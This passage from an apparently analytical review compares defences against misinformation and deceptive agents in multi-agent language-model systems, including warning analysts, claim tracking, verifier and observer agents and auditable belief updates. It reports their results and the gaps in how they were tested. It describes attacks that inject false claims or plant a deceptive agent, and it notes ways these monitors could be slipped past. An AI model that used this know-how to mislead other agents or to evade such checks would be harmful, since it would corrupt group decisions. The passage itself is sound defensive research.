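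These are the average belief scores for the hard false claims, on the same five-point scale as before:

| Model that reads the evidence | No evidence | Refined evidence, no warning | Warning by GPT-4.1 | Warning by GPT-5 | Warning by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
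| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Warnings by GPT-4.1 reversed 56% to 67% of the rise in belief caused by the false evidence. GPT-4.1 had also written that evidence, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a model is good at spotting deception similar to its own. Warnings by the other two analysts reversed only 20% to 35% of the rise, and every model still leaned towards belief after their warnings. Defenders rarely know which model an attacker used, so the lower figures are a better guide to how well warnings would work in practice.

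Qwen-turbo, which Wan and colleagues had described as caught in a "reasoning trap", had the lowest score of the four after GPT-4.1's warning. A model that builds carefully on the text it receives may also build carefully on a warning in that text.

A more serious problem is that the analyst is instructed to warn whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, which genuine evidence for a true claim also does. Wan and colleagues support their method by showing that GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, and that human experts judged 90% of a sample to be clearly supportive. Neither result shows that the analyst can recognise deception. Every claim in MisBelief is false, so an analyst that warned about everything would appear just as effective. The missing test would give the analyst honest articles about true events and measure how far its warnings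 lower belief in those events.

The warnings may still be useful to people. Experts rated 75% of them as helpful for social media users, who can check a claim after reading a warning.

### Correcting or blocking messages

A defence can also act on a message before the next agent reads it. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a defence of this kind that needs no training, and MisinfoTask, a benchmark for testing systems against misinformation attacks. ARGUS treats misinformation as an attack on the information that agents exchange while they work. Becker and colleagues write that it reasons about the goal of the task to find misleading information, then revises that information before it affects the result.

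Revising a message lets the agents continue working, but the system has to determine what should replace the false claim. A system guided by the goal may also leave false reports unrelated to the current question in the shared notes.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues take a different approach and track individual claims. Their system keeps a record, called a lineage graph, of each claim's source and time, and of which other claims support or contradict it. It marks each claim as confirmed or unverified. Suppose that the record already contains a patient's weight, 70 kg, and that the pharmacology agent writes: "The patient weighs 70 kg and can take 8,000 mg of acetaminophen a day." The system then works as follows:

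1. It holds the message back and uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to split it into two claims, one about the weight and one about the dose.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with the confirmed part of the record. A claim that follows from the record gets a green label, one that contradicts it gets a red label, and any other gets a yellow label. Here the weight is green and the dose is yellow.
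3. The operator's chosen setting determines what happens to yellow claims. In "speed" mode, the system passes them on with a note that they are uncertain. In "strict" mode it investigates all of them, and in "balanced" mode only those from influential agents, such as the one that writes the final summary.
4. To investigate a claim, the system searches a knowledge base and asks GPT-4o-mini for a verdict. If it finds the 4,000 mg limit, the dose turns red. If it finds nothing, the claim stays yellow.
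5. If any claim is red, the system returns the whole message to its sender with the contrary evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the red claims and sends the rest.
6. It updates the record, so that later messages face comparison with what it has confirmed.

Xie and colleagues tested this on three frameworks (MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph), using the bare and disguised false claims from their attack experiments. They counted a defence as successful if the final product neither contained nor relied on the false claim. For comparison, they asked agents to review and revise their own messages before sending them. The third column gives the average for disguised claims, which posed as company policy or as a security fix:

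| Defence | Success, all attacks | Success, disguised claims | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 6% | 13,212 | 101 |
| Claim tracking, speed | 89% | 86% | 20,789 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 90% | 30,947 | 179 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 56,314 | 215 |

Asking agents to review their own work achieved almost nothing here, while claim tracking helped a great deal. The 32% baseline matches the attack experiments, where the same three frameworks had no defence and still avoided the false claim about 32% of the time on average, because most bare falsehoods failed anyway.

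A separate test of strict mode shows that finding false claims does little good if the other agents still receive them. When the system found false claims but did not block them, it succeeded in 3% of cases, about the same as with no defence (2%). It succeeded in 14% when it blocked without the checks, and in 40% when it handled whole messages instead of single claims.

More checking usually helped, but not always, so an operator can't assume that the strictest mode is the safest for every system. When LangGraph groups received a false company policy during data analysis, the success rate rose from 20% in speed mode to 97.5% in strict mode. When they received a false security fix during general knowledge tasks, it fell from 82.5% in speed mode to 45% in strict mode.

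The measure also leaves out whether the group did its job, so a team that avoids the false claim but produces a useless report counts as a success. The design also favours whatever enters the record first. If the system wrongly confirms the 8,000 mg dose, a later message with the correct dose contradicts the record and gets a red label. After enough attempts, the system removes the correct dose. The evaluation planted false claims but did not test true corrections against a false record, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

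Operators can run the same process on old logs to see where a claim entered and which agents repeated it. This would help after an attack like the one by Ju and colleagues, in which the false fact kept spreading through the saved chats. Operators could look for every message that relied on the claim instead of deleting only the attacker's messages.

### Agents that watch the discussion

Two later experiments come close to the "guardian" agents that Ju and colleagues proposed but did not test.

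In the first test, Becker and colleagues added a verifier to the MINT debates. After the agents finished their discussion, the verifier listed every factual claim that the task did not support and judged whether each seemed plausible. The agents received this list before giving their final answers and voting. With one misinformed agent in the group, the verifier changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM.

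Becker and colleagues blame the timing, because the list arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. That is plausible, and their prompts suggest a second reason. The agents were instructed both to take the list into account and to extract the answer from their previous response without changing the text. An agent that followed the second instruction could act on the list only when it voted. The list was also not very selective. For example, the answer to a question about a country's calling code is never in the question, so the verifier would list true claims about the code along with false ones.

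The verifier is also hard to compare directly with the one-sentence warning, because the warning's large gains came when all three agents were misinformed, while the verifier's main results come from groups with only one misinformed agent. An experimenter could test timing properly by giving the same groups the same list, before the discussion in some runs and after it in others.

The second experiment used the stories about moved objects, such as the turnip. Yan and colleagues added three observers to groups with a deceptive agent. The observers had seen none of the moves and could use only the public testimony and discussion. At first they just read the finished discussion and voted. A majority of them chose the true location in 32 of 120 runs, about as often as the original participants (31). But a majority chose the false location in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants.

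In another version, the observers spoke at the end of each round, and the participants read their comments before voting. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%. Majorities for the true location fell too, and more groups ended without a consensus. Part of the drop in majorities comes from the counting rules. In the combined group of seven, a majority needs four votes, so if all three observers answer "unknown", all four participants have to agree on a location to reach one.

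The observers mentioned the true and false testimony about as often as the participants did, but rarely endorsed either. Yan and colleagues describe them as cautious but not corrective. Their caution was right, because the public record alone can't settle whether Hannah or Lucas is lying. The observers could stop a group from being sure without good reason, but they lacked the information to find the turnip.

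Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong decision is. Suppose that a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and no decision is worth 0. In Yan and colleagues' main experiment, deceived groups were right 14.2% of the time and wrong 43.3% of the time, so their average result was

0.142 − 0.433c

A group that never decided would do better than a deceived one whenever c, the cost of a wrong decision relative to the value of a right one, is above about a third. Honest groups were right 72.5% of the time and wrong 4.4%, so never deciding would beat them only if c were above 16. Cautious observers are therefore a good choice when a group probably contains a liar, but a poor one when it probably doesn't. Yan and colleagues added them only to deceived groups, so it is unknown how much they would hold back an honest group.

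These results suggest that a guardian agent that only reads the chat would probably make the group more hesitant. To make the group more accurate, the guardian would need access to a source the other agents lack, such as a database or the original document.

### Auditing changes to what an agent holds true

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer*, Li and colleagues propose that agents keep an explicit record of what they accept and why, and that software approve every change to it. Each entry has a strength, a level of uncertainty, links to its evidence, a rating of the source, and a score for how open it is to manipulation. When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change, and the software then checks where the evidence came from. It treats messages that trace back to one source as sharing that source, which would directly address the problem of counting one report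 several times.

The software also limits the size of each change. The largest it allows is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, r measures signs of pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η sets the overall scale. With η = 1 and u = 0.25, a well-supported message (Q = 0.8, r = 0.1) can change the strength of a belief by up to 0.54. A high-pressure message with little evidence (Q = 0.2, r = 0.6) can change it by at most 0.06. If the second message would otherwise raise the strength from 0.1 to 0.9, the software would limit it to 0.16.

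The formula seems wrong to permit a smaller change when the agent is more uncertain. Under Bayes' rule, an unsure agent should usually change its belief more in response to good evidence than a confident one should. Taken literally, the formula would prevent a completely uncertain agent (u = 1) from ever learning anything about the claim.

Li and colleagues have tested parts of the proposal. They first ran simulations in which they chose how beliefs would change with and without the safeguard, so the simulations illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it. On deceptive requests involving images, a prototype reduced unsafe answers from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. A stricter threshold reduced unsafe answers to 1.8% but blocked 18.7% of harmless cases. The prototype also stopped every attack in another set, which used malicious tools and false notes in memory, but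 so did a simple list of approved tools.

The most relevant test gave a GPT-4o-mini agent information over four rounds. Some attacks repeated one source under several names. Others used a trusted source that gradually changed its claims, or built up more confidence than the evidence justified. The test also included harmless updates, including well-supported true corrections from trusted sources.

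| Defence | Unsafe changes accepted | Harmless changes wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| List of verified sources | 24 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Classifier based on provenance | 20 of 240 | 10 of 219 |
| Full system | 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Full system without checks for shared sources and accumulated confidence | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |

The perfect score on both sides is impressive, and the last row shows that it depended entirely on the two removed checks. But the researchers built the attacks around the weaknesses these checks look for, and the software had reliable records of where each message came from. Li and colleagues list forged provenance and corrupted source records as future tests. Another useful test would be a correct message from an unknown source, because the only source for a fact often has no track record.

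The part of the proposal that deals with groups of agents would reduce the influence of an apparent consensus when the agents share sources, seem to be coordinating, or offer little evidence. It remains untested because the reported experiments examine only single agents or single responses.

### What the tests measured

The defences differ in when they act, what they can consult and what their tests included:

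| Defence | When it acts | What it can check against | True information in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning | Before and during the discussion | The agents' own knowledge | Yes |
| Deceptive Intent Shielding | Before a model reads the evidence | The analyst's own knowledge | No true claims in MisBelief |
| Claim tracking | Before a message arrives | A record of claims and a knowledge base | No true corrections to a false record |
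| Verifier | After the discussion | The task and its own knowledge | Not in the main results |
| Active observers | During the discussion | Public testimony only | True testimony, but no honest groups |
| Auditable belief updates | Before an agent accepts a change | Records of provenance | Yes, from trusted sources |

Defences seem to work better when they act early, since the most effective ones reached agents before or while they formed an answer. This evidence is indirect because no study tested the same defence at different points. Two results for claim tracking suggest that being able to stop a message also matters. The system did not help when it could only detect false claims, and its speed mode, which does not look anything up, still succeeded in 89% of cases.

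The benefit of independent evidence is less clear. Moving from speed to strict mode adds a search for evidence on every uncertain claim, but this raised average success by only five percentage points. The researchers also built the knowledge base themselves. In ordinary use, a knowledge base may lack the relevant fact or contain an attacker's edits.

The tests also measure success differently. Becker and colleagues measured correct answers, and by that standard the warning recovers part of the loss and the verifier recovers none. Xie and colleagues counted results without the false claim, and Wan and colleagues measured how strongly models believed falsehoods. A defence can do well on either of these last two measures without helping agents reach the correct answer, as the active observers did when they replaced many wrong decisions with no decision. A 90% fall in false majorities, a rise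 to 94% defence success and an 18-point gain in accuracy are therefore not comparable.

None of these tests included an attacker who studied the defence and changed tactics to beat it. Yan and colleagues' deceptive agent could respond to what others said but had to keep to one prepared story. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers that adapt as the conversation develops. Hu and colleagues misled models with selected posts that were mostly true, a method that might also defeat claim tracking. A system that checks such posts one by one could confirm each of them and pass on the whole misleading sequence as verified.
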